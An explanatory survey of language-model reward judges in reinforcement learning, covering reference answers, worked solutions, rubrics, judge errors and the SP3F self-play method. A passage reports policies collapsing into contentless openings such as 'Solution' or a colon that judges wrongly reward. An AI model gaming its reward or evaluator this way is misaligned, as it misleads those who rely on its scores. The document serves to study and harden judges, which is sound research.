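# Reward judges that see the reference solution, and whether they reward reasoning or only right answers

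## What a reward judge is and what it may be shown

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece) use it after a first round of training on written text, often to improve mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps. The language model being trained is usually called the *policy*, and the score is called the *reward*.

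For many mathematics problems, a short program can compute the reward by extracting the final answer from the response and comparing it with the known value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this method simple but brittle, since a policy can solve the problem and still lose the reward by formatting the answer differently. The method also doesn't work for tasks that have no checkable answer, such as open-ended requests for help. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian-language model whose developers trained a judge for that reason.

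A *judge* is a language model whose verdict on the policy's response serves as the reward. The verdict may be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a choice between two responses. Unlike a program that only compares answers, a judge can assess the steps that lead to them. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) added a judge to the training of a multilingual mathematics model because a judge can pick out the better attempt even when a weak policy gets every answer wrong.

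Developers can also give the judge material that the policy never sees, such as the correct answer or a full worked solution. This usually makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, but it may also lead the judge to reward agreement with the answer and overlook the reasoning.

### From verdict to reward

Much of the work on reward judges uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same question several times, and the responses differ because the policy picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The judge scores every response. The algorithm then measures each score against the rest of the group:

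advantage of response *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model keep the changes small. The DeepSeekMath team sampled groups of 64 responses per question, *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 32, and Sutawika and colleagues used groups of 8.

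Because of the subtraction, only differences within a group matter. If the judge's score is the whole reward and every response gets 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward that combines a judge's score for the reasoning with a check on the result. It includes a short proof that when the judge's score is constant, the check alone determines the ranking. A judge that gives every response the same high score therefore doesn't help separate good reasoning from bad, even if each score looks sensible.

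The same advantage also applies to every token of the response, so a false step in a high-scoring response becomes more likely along with everything around it. *Grad2Reward* (2026) criticises this uniform treatment because the judge processes the whole response but training keeps only the final verdict.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, one marked as better, to favour the better one. It does not use a separate reward score.

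### Reasoning chain and final answer

A response to a reasoning problem has a *reasoning chain* (the written steps) and a *final answer* that follows from them. Developers usually make the policy mark the boundary between the two. For example, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a training prompt that requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer, without explanation, inside another.

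Either part can be right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives each response two indicators. One equals 1 if the chain is logically accurate and complete, the other equals 1 if the answer is correct, and both are otherwise 0. That makes four cases. Take this problem:

*A coat costs 80 euros. The shop raises the price by 25%, then takes 10% off the new price. What does the coat cost now?*

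| Case | Reasoning chain | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100. 10% of 100 is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. | 90 |
| Flawed chain, right answer | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100. The discount is 10% of the original 80, which is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. | 90 |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100. 10% of 100 is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. | 100 |
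| Flawed chain, wrong answer | A rise of 25% and a cut of 10% make a rise of 15%. 15% of 80 is 12, and 80 + 12 = 92. | 92 |

The flawed chain with the right answer contains two errors that cancel. It applies the discount to the original price instead of the raised one, and it miscalculates 10% of 80, which is 8. In the sound chain with the wrong answer, the policy worked out 90 but then copied down an earlier figure. The response that ends in 92 makes the most natural mistake of the set, and it reads well.

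Suppose these four responses form one GRPO group and the reward depends on the answer alone. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the response whose errors cancel as much as the one with correct working. It also discourages a response whose reasoning was sound until one bad line at the end.

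A judge can do better only if it sees the chain of reasoning, and some judges do not. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the policy reasons in hidden text that the judge never sees, and the length of that reasoning drifted during training. A bonus for length drove the reasoning to zero. A two-sided length target still shortened it by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a benchmark, by more than 25 points. The length terms caused some of this damage, but because the judge could not see the reasoning, its reward gave the policy no direct incentive to keep it.

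### What goes into the judge's prompt

A *reference-free judge* sees only the question and the candidate responses. *J-Zero* (2026) includes such a prompt for analysing a judge's training data. Under this prompt, the judge must choose between two responses. For mathematics, it must work out the final answer itself and give priority to whether each response's final answer is correct, followed by the validity and clarity of the reasoning. A judge can therefore favour the final answer over the reasoning because of its instructions, even when the prompt contains no reference solution.

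A *privileged judge* sees something more. Four kinds of material recur, and for the coat problem they might look like this:

| Material | Text in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | Correct answer: 90. |
| Gold rationale | 25% of 80 is 20, so the new price is 100. 10% of 100 is 10. 100 − 10 = 90. |
| Gold judgment | Response A is better than response B. A takes the discount from the raised price of 100. B takes it from the original 80 and also miscalculates 10% of 80. |
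| Rubric | Finds the raised price of 100 (3 points). Takes the discount from the raised price (4 points). Gives 90 as the final answer (3 points). |

A *reference answer* is the known correct final answer without the steps. A *gold rationale*, or reference solution, is a full worked solution that experts or developers accept as correct. Sutawika and colleagues give the judge a gold rationale in English, along with the question and two responses that may be in other languages. They instruct the judge to prefer the response whose meaning and intent are closest to the solution's, but don't specify how much weight to give the steps and how much to give the final answer. Their reference-free version omits the solution and asks which response is preferable, although its opening lines still state that the judge will be given a correct solution.

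A *gold judgment* is an accepted explanation of why one response is better than another, unlike a gold rationale, which is about the problem itself. Gold judgments are of limited use during training because the policy keeps producing new responses that nobody has written a judgment for. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest giving the judge earlier ratings as examples, preferably ratings of other models' responses to the same question, with the reasons attached.

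*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example of a gold judgment. A user asks for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and a message about playing in advance. The expert prefers response B, noting that response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose B. The reasons o3 gives match three of the expert's four points, but those from o3-mini concern emojis, labels and layout, and match none. Anyone who checked only the verdicts would rate the two judges equal on this example.

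A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria. In Bhattarai and colleagues' definition, each criterion has a weight, a description, elements the response must contain, expected keywords and a verification method. The judge scores each criterion from zero to its full weight, and the reward is the sum of the scores divided by the total weight.

With the rubric in the table above, the sound chain with the right answer earns 1.0, the flawed chain with the right answer 0.6, the sound chain with the wrong answer 0.7, and the flawed chain with the wrong answer 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.17, +0.07, +0.34 and −1.58, respectively. The response whose errors cancel keeps only a small positive advantage. Moving one point of weight from the final answer to the discount step lowers that advantage to about −0.20, so a small choice in writing the rubric decides whether training strengthens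 or weakens the response. These figures assume that the judge applies the criteria correctly.

Zhou and colleagues list other kinds of material, including cached search results for factual questions and written descriptions of images. Judges are also commonly shown a combination of materials. Bhattarai and colleagues, for example, show their judge a rubric and the passage from a scientific document that the question is based on.

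### Where "privileged information" comes from

The term is older than language-model judges. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, argued that machine learning had given the teacher no important role. In the classical setting, a learner receives only labelled examples. They proposed that a teacher also supply hidden information, such as the explanations, comments and comparisons found in human teaching. Vapnik had sketched the idea earlier in an afterword to one of his books, calling it "learning using hidden information".

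In the notation of Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), the classical learner trains on pairs (*x*, *y*), an example and its label, while the new learner trains on triplets (*x*, *x*\*, *y*), where *x*\* is the teacher's extra material. This material is privileged because it is available for the training set but not for the test set. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the 2009 paper, gives a medical example in which *x* is a patient's current symptoms, *y* is the outcome of treatment after a year, and *x*\* is how the symptoms developed over three months. Old records contain all three, but a doctor with a new patient has only the current symptoms to predict from. The appeal of privileged material is that it can help the learner reach a good classifier much faster, under conditions that Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) set out in *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information*.

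A reward judge only partly fits Vapnik and Vashist's account, in which the learner receives the extra material during training and must later work without it. In reinforcement learning, the judge sees the material for every training question, while the policy never sees it and receives only a number for each response. The judge is used only during training, so it never has to work without the material. Bhattarai and colleagues compare the arrangement to an examiner with an answer key.

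The difference removes a safeguard. A learner that relied too heavily on *x*\* would do badly on test data, where *x*\* is missing, and its developers would find out. Ordinary training includes no such test for a judge that merely looks for "90" at the end of each response, so someone has to design one.

### What can go wrong with and without the solution

Without the reference solution, a judge may reward plausible errors. Zhou and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because developers want models to grade tasks that those models cannot yet do. For example, a judge that tends to add percentages together will accept the wrong price of 92 euros for a coat. Strong judges also make such mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reproduces a fluent solution that a strong judge accepted even though its final answer was 31 and the reference answer was 41. A single mistake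 does little harm, but a repeated one does more because each training update makes the policy more likely to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

A judge that sees the reference solution may reward a right answer whatever the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues say the main advantage of a reference solution is that the judge can see which response comes closest to it without having to solve the problem. But the easiest things to compare are the final answers. A judge that compares only those gives full reward to the response with the cancelling errors and none to the one with the copying slip, as a short program would have done with far less computation. A gold rationale contains the step that exposes the error, since it takes 10% of 100 and the flawed chain takes 10% of 80, but this helps only if the judge compares the steps. Developers may also be slow to notice when a judge doesn't, because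 most mathematics benchmarks score the final answer and so count a policy that reaches 90 by two cancelling errors as correct.

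## Choosing between a reference answer and a full worked solution

A reference answer adds one line to the judge's prompt and makes judging much easier. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much easier by testing judges that are given the correct answer. It has 1,000 questions in general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response from a language model. At least two people checked every label. The judge replies yes or no to each response, so guessing would score about 50%.

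The open model Qwen3-32B agreed with the human labels 95.8% of the time when the prompt included the reference answer and 78.9% when it didn't. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.3% to 75.0% without the reference answer, while the smallest model, with one billion parameters, stayed near 44%. The reference answer probably doesn't account for the whole difference. When Yan and colleagues removed it, they also removed an instruction to ignore errors in the working. The labels concern the answer, so a judge that rejected a right answer because of bad working would be counted as wrong.

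A judge can also grade answers that a simple program often gets wrong. The program in the same test, math-verify, scored 85.6% on numerical answers but only 55.0% on multiple-choice questions and 51.6% on answers in words. Such grading errors can ruin a training run. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. When a rule-based check replaced the judge, the policy learned to abstain on nearly every question. Its share of correct answers minus its share of wrong ones was −3.6%, compared with 37.2% for the policy trained with the judge.

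### Why an answer-only judge cannot reward reasoning

Write a response as *o* = (*c*, *a*), where *c* is the reasoning chain and *a* the final answer. Let *a*\* be the reference answer, and let *m*(*a*, *a*\*) equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. An answer-only judge gives the reward

*R*(*q*, *a*\*, *o*) = *f*(*q*, *m*(*a*, *a*\*))

for a question *q* and some scoring rule *f*. Now take two responses with the same answer and different chains, *o*₁ = (*c*₁, *a*) and *o*₂ = (*c*₂, *a*). Then

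*R*(*q*, *a*\*, *o*₁) = *f*(*q*, *m*(*a*, *a*\*)) = *R*(*q*, *a*\*, *o*₂).

The chain doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot affect the reward, whether the judge awards 0 and 1 or 0.2 and 0.9. The two coat responses that end in 90 therefore get equal advantages, however capable the judge is.

Sound reasoning can still benefit indirectly. Averaged over many attempts, the reward for writing a chain *c* is

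*f*(*q*, 0) + [*f*(*q*, 1) − *f*(*q*, 0)] × P(the answer matches | *c*),

so if *f* pays more for a match, a chain that leads to the right answer more often earns more. Errors rarely cancel, and a policy that takes discounts from the wrong price will usually lose reward on other problems. But a program that compared answers correctly would exert the same pressure. The judge's ability to read the working adds nothing to it.

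The argument depends on how the judge scores a response, which the contents of the prompt don't determine. Yan and colleagues show their judge the whole response, including the reasoning chain. If the chain influences the verdict despite the judge's instructions, the equality above no longer holds, but the influence may come from length or a confident tone as easily as from valid steps.

### What a full solution adds, and why the instruction matters

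A full worked solution gives the judge intermediate results to compare with those in the response. In the coat problem, the judge can use them to find the two cancelling errors and to see that the response ending in 100 had reached 90 before the copying error. Two responses with the same final answer can therefore receive different rewards.

Whether a judge that sees the reference solution rewards reasoning or only right answers depends on what the developer asks for. Yan and colleagues instruct their judge to compare only final results and "not consider whether there are any errors in the process". They also forbid it to check the answer for itself. If a full solution replaced the reference answer in this prompt, the judge would still grade only the final answer, because its instructions would be the same.

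Sutawika and colleagues prompt the judge to pick the response closer to a worked solution, so the steps can count, but the prompt doesn't specify how much. A judge following it can choose by the final answer alone when the answers differ, but has to consider something else when they are the same.

Wei and colleagues use separate prompts for the outcome and the reasoning, and both include the correct answer. Under the outcome prompt, the judge must treat that answer as always correct and give 1 to a prediction that matches it. Under the reasoning prompt, the judge must assess whether the reasoning addresses the question and provides precise, relevant information for answering it correctly. The judge isn't asked to check whether each step follows from the one before. The flawed chain for the coat problem stays on the subject and gives precise figures, so a judge could give it full marks for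 reasoning while following the prompt.

| Prompt | Material shown | What the judge decides | Role of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Reference answer | Whether the final results agree | Excluded by instruction |
| Sutawika and colleagues | Gold rationale | Which response is closer in meaning and intent | Left to the judge |
| Wei and colleagues, outcome | Reference answer | Whether the prediction matches | None required |
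| Wei and colleagues, reasoning | Reference answer | Whether the reasoning is relevant and precise | Relevance counts, validity goes unmentioned |

A separate score for reasoning may also partly reflect whether the answer is correct. Wei and colleagues applied their second prompt to responses from Llama-3.1-8B before training. The judge approved the reasoning in 92% of the correct responses, 12.1% of the wrong ones and none of the abstentions. They take this as evidence that accuracy and good reasoning go together, which is plausible, but the judge was given the correct answer and may have approved any reasoning that led to it. The zero for abstentions is a reason for caution, since a response can contain sound reasoning for why its sources don't settle a question. Telling the two explanations apart would require grading the same reasoning chains without knowing the answers.

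Adding this score to the reward had a small effect. Training on the outcome alone raised the reasoning score from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding half the reasoning score to the outcome reward raised it to 59.1%, but lowered the balance of correct over wrong answers by about one point. Another version multiplied the outcome reward by one plus the reasoning score, which produced a reasoning score of 54.7%, lower than with no reasoning reward. This formula is flawed because good reasoning increases the penalty for a wrong answer from −1 to −2.

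### When the judge overrides the reference

All these prompts depend on the judge using the material it receives. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by giving judges false references. They took questions from four factual question collections and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one. In the main version, they used a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they also wrote two candidate answers in full sentences, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the false one.

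The judge only had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference, so with a false reference it should accept the false candidate and reject the true one. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected everything would score 50%.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the false ones. It accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched the false reference and rejected 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, so it rejected most answers of both kinds. Llama-3.3-70B fell further, from 96.0% to 36.2%, and accepted the true answer more often than not, even though the reference in its prompt contradicted it. More plausible false answers caused smaller drops. GPT-5, the strongest of the 13 judges, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the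 four collections.

Size alone didn't help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason before judging increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this extra reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. For example, when the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge noted that the reference was wrong and rejected the candidate that matched it.

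It is unclear how much this matters in training, where most references are correct. The danger there is that a judge with a false belief overrides a true reference. In another test, Lee and colleagues selected questions that the judge had answered differently from the dataset, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On one of the question collections, accuracy was almost the same with either reference. The original reference was the one that disagreed with the judge in this test, so the judges seem able to follow a correct answer they hadn't produced. Conflict may reduce accuracy most when the judge has a strong belief and the reference looks absurd. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found larger drops for well-known names and for facts that never change.

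The tests covered only short factual answers. A mathematics judge gets its competing answer by solving the problem, and it may treat a result it has just calculated differently from a memorized fact.

### When a response with no content wins the reward

Judges with a reference answer can also accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even once the policy was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

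GRPO magnifies this kind of mistake, especially on hard questions, where fewer other responses earn a reward. Suppose a group contains seven real but wrong attempts and one response that says only "Solution", and the judge accepts only that one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the empty response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each real attempt gets about −0.38.

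Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges, using five question sets. Some strings were opening phrases in several languages, and others were a colon, a full stop, a comma or a single blank space. None could be a correct response, so the share a judge accepted is its false-positive rate.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one dataset |
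|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's highest rate was for a blank space, on a set of school competition problems.

Ordinary checks of a judge's quality wouldn't reveal this. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88. But training moves the policy away from normal responses and towards whatever the judge accepts, so a developer also needs to test the judge on responses that no genuine attempt at the problem would produce.

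Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem by training a judge on examples of it. They started with 160,000 judged responses from earlier work and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, which they labelled as wrong. None of the ten test strings was among the added sentences. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted the contentless strings 12.6% of the time on average. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the 20,000 sentences reduced it to 0.1%. On normal responses, the retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as before. Zhao and colleagues left for later work phrases that come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

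Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, also helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average rate on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees the question may start solving it and then grade its own solution, but Zhao and colleagues don't settle the cause. On the two sets of more general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Outside mathematics, a judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer. Removing the question also makes it harder to reward reasoning, because a judge can hardly assess the steps of a solution without knowing the problem.

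Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### When the reference is wrong

A judge that reliably follows its reference also follows the reference's mistakes. Suppose the dataset wrongly gives 92 as the price of the coat. Of the four responses to that problem, the judge then rewards only the one that adds the percentages together. That response gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other three get −0.58 each, including the one with sound reasoning and the right answer.

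In Lee and colleagues' test with random false references on SciQ, GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the false answers that matched the reference and rejected 91.8% of the true ones. That is correct for a judge told to follow the reference, but in training it would reward nearly every error in the dataset. GPT-4o followed the references less closely and would have withheld the reward from most of the false answers. A developer therefore has to choose between a judge that may override good references and one that will enforce bad ones. If the references haven't been checked, the developer could have the judge report any disagreement with them and leave those questions out of training until a person has reviewed them.

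A gold rationale can be wrong in more ways than a reference answer, because one of its steps may be false even when its final answer is right. If the flawed chain from the coat problem were the accepted solution, a check of the dataset's final answers would miss the error, since its answer of 90 is correct. The error would not affect a judge that compared only answers, but a judge that compared steps would favor responses that repeat it, and might mark down a response with correct working for departing from the solution.

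### When a valid solution takes another route

Even a perfect gold rationale usually shows one method. The coat problem has another, because a rise of 25% and a cut of 10% each multiply the price and the order doesn't matter:

*10% of 80 is 8, and 80 − 8 = 72. 25% of 72 is 18, and 72 + 18 = 90.*

This chain is valid, but apart from the final 90 it shares no result with the gold rationale, which goes through 20, 100 and 10. The flawed chain with the cancelling errors goes through the same three numbers. A judge asked for the response closest to the gold rationale would reward resemblance as well as a right answer, so it has good grounds to prefer the flawed chain to the valid one. The valid chain even contains the phrase "10% of 80", which marks the error in the flawed chain. The rubric for the same problem has a similar weakness, since it gives three points for finding the raised price of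 100.

Even with final answers, judges have trouble recognising a correct response that differs from the reference. Yan and colleagues found that they often reject a correct list of values in a different order from the reference, or a correct formula that the policy hasn't simplified. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numerical answers but 78.1% on equations, where the same answer can take many forms. Recognising that two whole arguments are both valid is probably harder than recognising that two equations are equivalent.

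Proofs would be the best test because they have no final answer to match, so the judge has to assess the argument. Yan and colleagues excluded them because, they said, proofs need more specialised methods, such as Lean 4, a formal language in which a computer can check each step. Lee, Zhao and Wei and their colleagues also gave their judges answers without worked solutions. Their experiments therefore don't measure how much a worked solution improves a judge's assessment of reasoning, or how often it leads the judge to reject a valid alternative. The coat example shows only that such rejections can occur.

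A developer can tell the judge to accept any valid method and use the worked solution only as a guide. This removes the penalty for originality if the judge can verify an unfamiliar argument by itself, but the solution was supplied because the judge might not be able to do that. The judge can compare a response with the solution step by step when both use the same method, but when the methods differ, it can compare only the final answers and must check the rest unaided. Supplying several worked solutions for each problem would make such mismatches less common, but they would all have to be written and checked.

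## Turning comparisons against a gold rationale into a self-play reward

Language models usually reason better in English than in languages with less training text, and worked solutions in those languages are scarce. Sutawika and colleagues therefore designed SP3F (Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback) to use English solutions. A judge that sees these solutions compares a policy's responses with each other, and each response is rewarded for the comparisons it wins. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, to reason in 18 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Telugu and Yoruba.

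### Fine-tuning on translated solutions

The training problems come from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics with English solutions. GPT-5-Nano translated the problems and solutions into the training languages. In the first stage, the policy learns to reproduce each translated solution from its translated problem. The judge later uses the original English solutions as gold rationales. Sutawika and colleagues point out that a stronger model can write these solutions, so a gold rationale may contain a language model's errors.

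The fine-tuning stage is meant to give the policy a reasonable chance of reaching the right answer before reinforcement learning begins. It worked for English but not for the weakest languages. On MGSM, a set of simple multilingual word problems, fine-tuning raised the English score from 40.6% to 72.5%, while the Swahili score went from 0.8% to 0.6%. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 95% of groups of eight responses contain no right answer. The policy learns nothing from such a group if only the final answer counts, but a judge can still rank the wrong attempts.

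### From verdicts to a win rate

In the second stage, the policy writes eight responses to each problem. The judge reads the problem, the English solution and two of the responses, writes an analysis and picks one. It does this for all 28 pairs, and for each pair in both orders, because judges often favour the response in a particular position. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) equal 1 if the judge picks response *i* when *i* comes first and *j* second, and 0 if it picks *j*. The result for the pair is

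*p*(*i*, *j*) = [*J*(*i*, *j*) + 1 − *J*(*j*, *i*)] / 2

This is 1 if response *i* wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. A judge that always picks the first response therefore produces nothing but ties. The win rate is the average result against the other responses in a group of *N*:

*w*(*i*) = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ *p*(*i*, *j*), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

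The full reward adds three automatic checks:

reward(*i*) = accuracy(*i*) + format(*i*) + language(*i*) + *w*(*i*)

Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct, format is 1 if the policy puts that answer in the required box, and language is 1 if at least 70% of the response is in the right language. Otherwise, each is 0. The 70% threshold allows for mathematical symbols. Sutawika and colleagues chose a threshold after finding that a reward proportional to the share of text in the right language could lead the policy to write very short responses.

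Each comparison splits one point between two responses, so the win rates in a group always average 0.5. A policy can't raise the average by making all its responses more appealing to the judge. If it wrote "Solution" eight times, as in the collapsed training run that Zhao and colleagues described, every response would tie. But a single empty response among seven real attempts could still win if the judge wrongly preferred it.

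The comparisons require many verdicts. Each problem takes 56, and training ran for 500 steps of 32 problems each, for a total of 896,000 verdicts. Scoring every response once would have taken 128,000.

The accuracy term limits how much the judge can penalize flawed reasoning. A right answer earns one point, which is also the most a response can earn from the judge. If two responses pass the same format and language checks, the one with the right answer always scores at least as high as the one with the wrong answer. They tie only if the wrong one wins all its comparisons and the right one loses all of its own.

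Take the four responses to the coat problem as a group, and suppose the judge weighs the steps so heavily that it ranks the sound chain with the copying slip above the flawed chain with the right answer:

| Response | Accuracy | Win rate | Sum | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Flawed chain, right answer | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.33 |
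| Sound chain, wrong answer | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

SP3F uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the last column gives the advantages. The response whose errors cancel still gets a positive advantage, but less than the +0.5 it would get from accuracy alone. It would get −0.17 from the win rate alone. The judge's assessment of the reasoning therefore has the most effect when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, because only in those cases the accuracy term adds nothing to the advantages.

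### What a cycle does to a fitted score

A more common way to use comparisons is to fit a score to them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response *i* a number *s*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these scores for new responses. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can match all three preferences, because they would have to satisfy *s*_A > *s*_B > *s*_C > *s*_A.

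Language-model judges produce such cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare responses from three models at a time on a range of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of the gap. Eight responses from the same policy are likely to be close in quality, and they contain 56 sets of three, so there are many chances for a cycle.

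The win-rate reward comes from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), two of whom later worked on SP3F. They treat training as a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred response wins. The solution is a *minimax winner*, a mix of responses that no other response beats more than half the time. Such a mix always exists, even when the preferences are cyclic. Because the game is the same for both players, Swamy and colleagues could prove that a single policy playing against itself finds the solution, so there is no need to train a second one.

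The effect appears in a group of eight responses of kinds A, B and C, where preferences between kinds follow the cycle above and responses of the same kind tie.

| Kind | Number in an early group | Win rate | Number in a later group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.64 |
| C | 2 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.50 |

In the early group, A is the most common kind, so C earns the most because it beats A. For example, each C response beats four As, ties with the other C and loses to two Bs, which makes 4.5 wins out of 7. The update then makes C more common. In the later group, C is the most common kind, so B earns the most because it beats C. The rewards change as the policy changes, so no kind stays ahead permanently. In the idealised game, the policy writes all three equally often on average over training.

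A score that developers fit once and never update behaves differently. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the fit gives all three kinds the same score and predicts a 50% chance for verdicts the judge always gives. If noise puts C slightly ahead, the policy will learn to write C almost exclusively, although B always beats it. In a small test by Swamy and colleagues with three options and cyclic preferences, training on a fitted reward usually ended with the policy choosing one option, while their method came very close to the minimax winner.

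Their other tests used simulated robots, and they left language models to later work. They compared each new attempt with a list of recent ones, which doesn't carry over to language models because the responses being compared have to answer the same question. Sampling a group of responses for each question solves this, and GRPO already does that. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also turns language-model training into a two-player game, again because Bradley-Terry scores can't represent cyclic preferences.

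The case against fitted scores is limited. When every response in a group meets every other equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks them in the same order as their win rates, because the fitted scores reproduce each response's number of wins. Whether the reward keeps up with the policy matters more. Swamy and colleagues accept that a reward model refitted often enough on new responses might reach the same solution on average. Xu and colleagues themselves recommend Bradley-Terry scores for ranking models, provided that every model meets every other. This method had a rank correlation of 96.4% with a leaderboard based on human votes, up from 95.0% when all models were measured against one fixed opponent. Sutawika and colleagues didn't train a version of SP3F with a fitted score or with a separate score for each response, so their results don't show how much the win rate itself contributes.

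Swamy and colleagues had in mind cycles that arise when people have different tastes, where a mix of responses is a reasonable compromise. In mathematics, if three attempts at a problem have a true order of quality, a cycle means that at least one verdict is wrong. Win rates keep such errors from pushing the policy towards an arbitrary favourite, but a balanced mix of the three attempts is no closer to sound reasoning. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies from training, while SP3F produces a single model.

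### Results with and without the judge

Sutawika and colleagues tested the policy on two sets of mathematics problems and two other tests. MT Math100 contains translated competition problems that are harder than those in MGSM. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and Global MMLU Lite tests general knowledge. Training used only mathematics. The scores are percentages of correct final answers, averaged over eight responses per question:

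| Model | Average | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.79 | 22.15 | 21.16 | 7.52 | 8.34 |
| After fine-tuning | 21.70 | 33.66 | 26.72 | 12.94 | 13.48 |
| Then trained on the automatic checks alone | 57.79 | 65.34 | 44.50 | 68.18 | 53.15 |
| Then trained on the checks and the judge (SP3F) | 61.91 | 72.50 | 56.84 | 67.54 | 50.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.87 | 66.36 | 52.12 | 56.79 | 48.20 |

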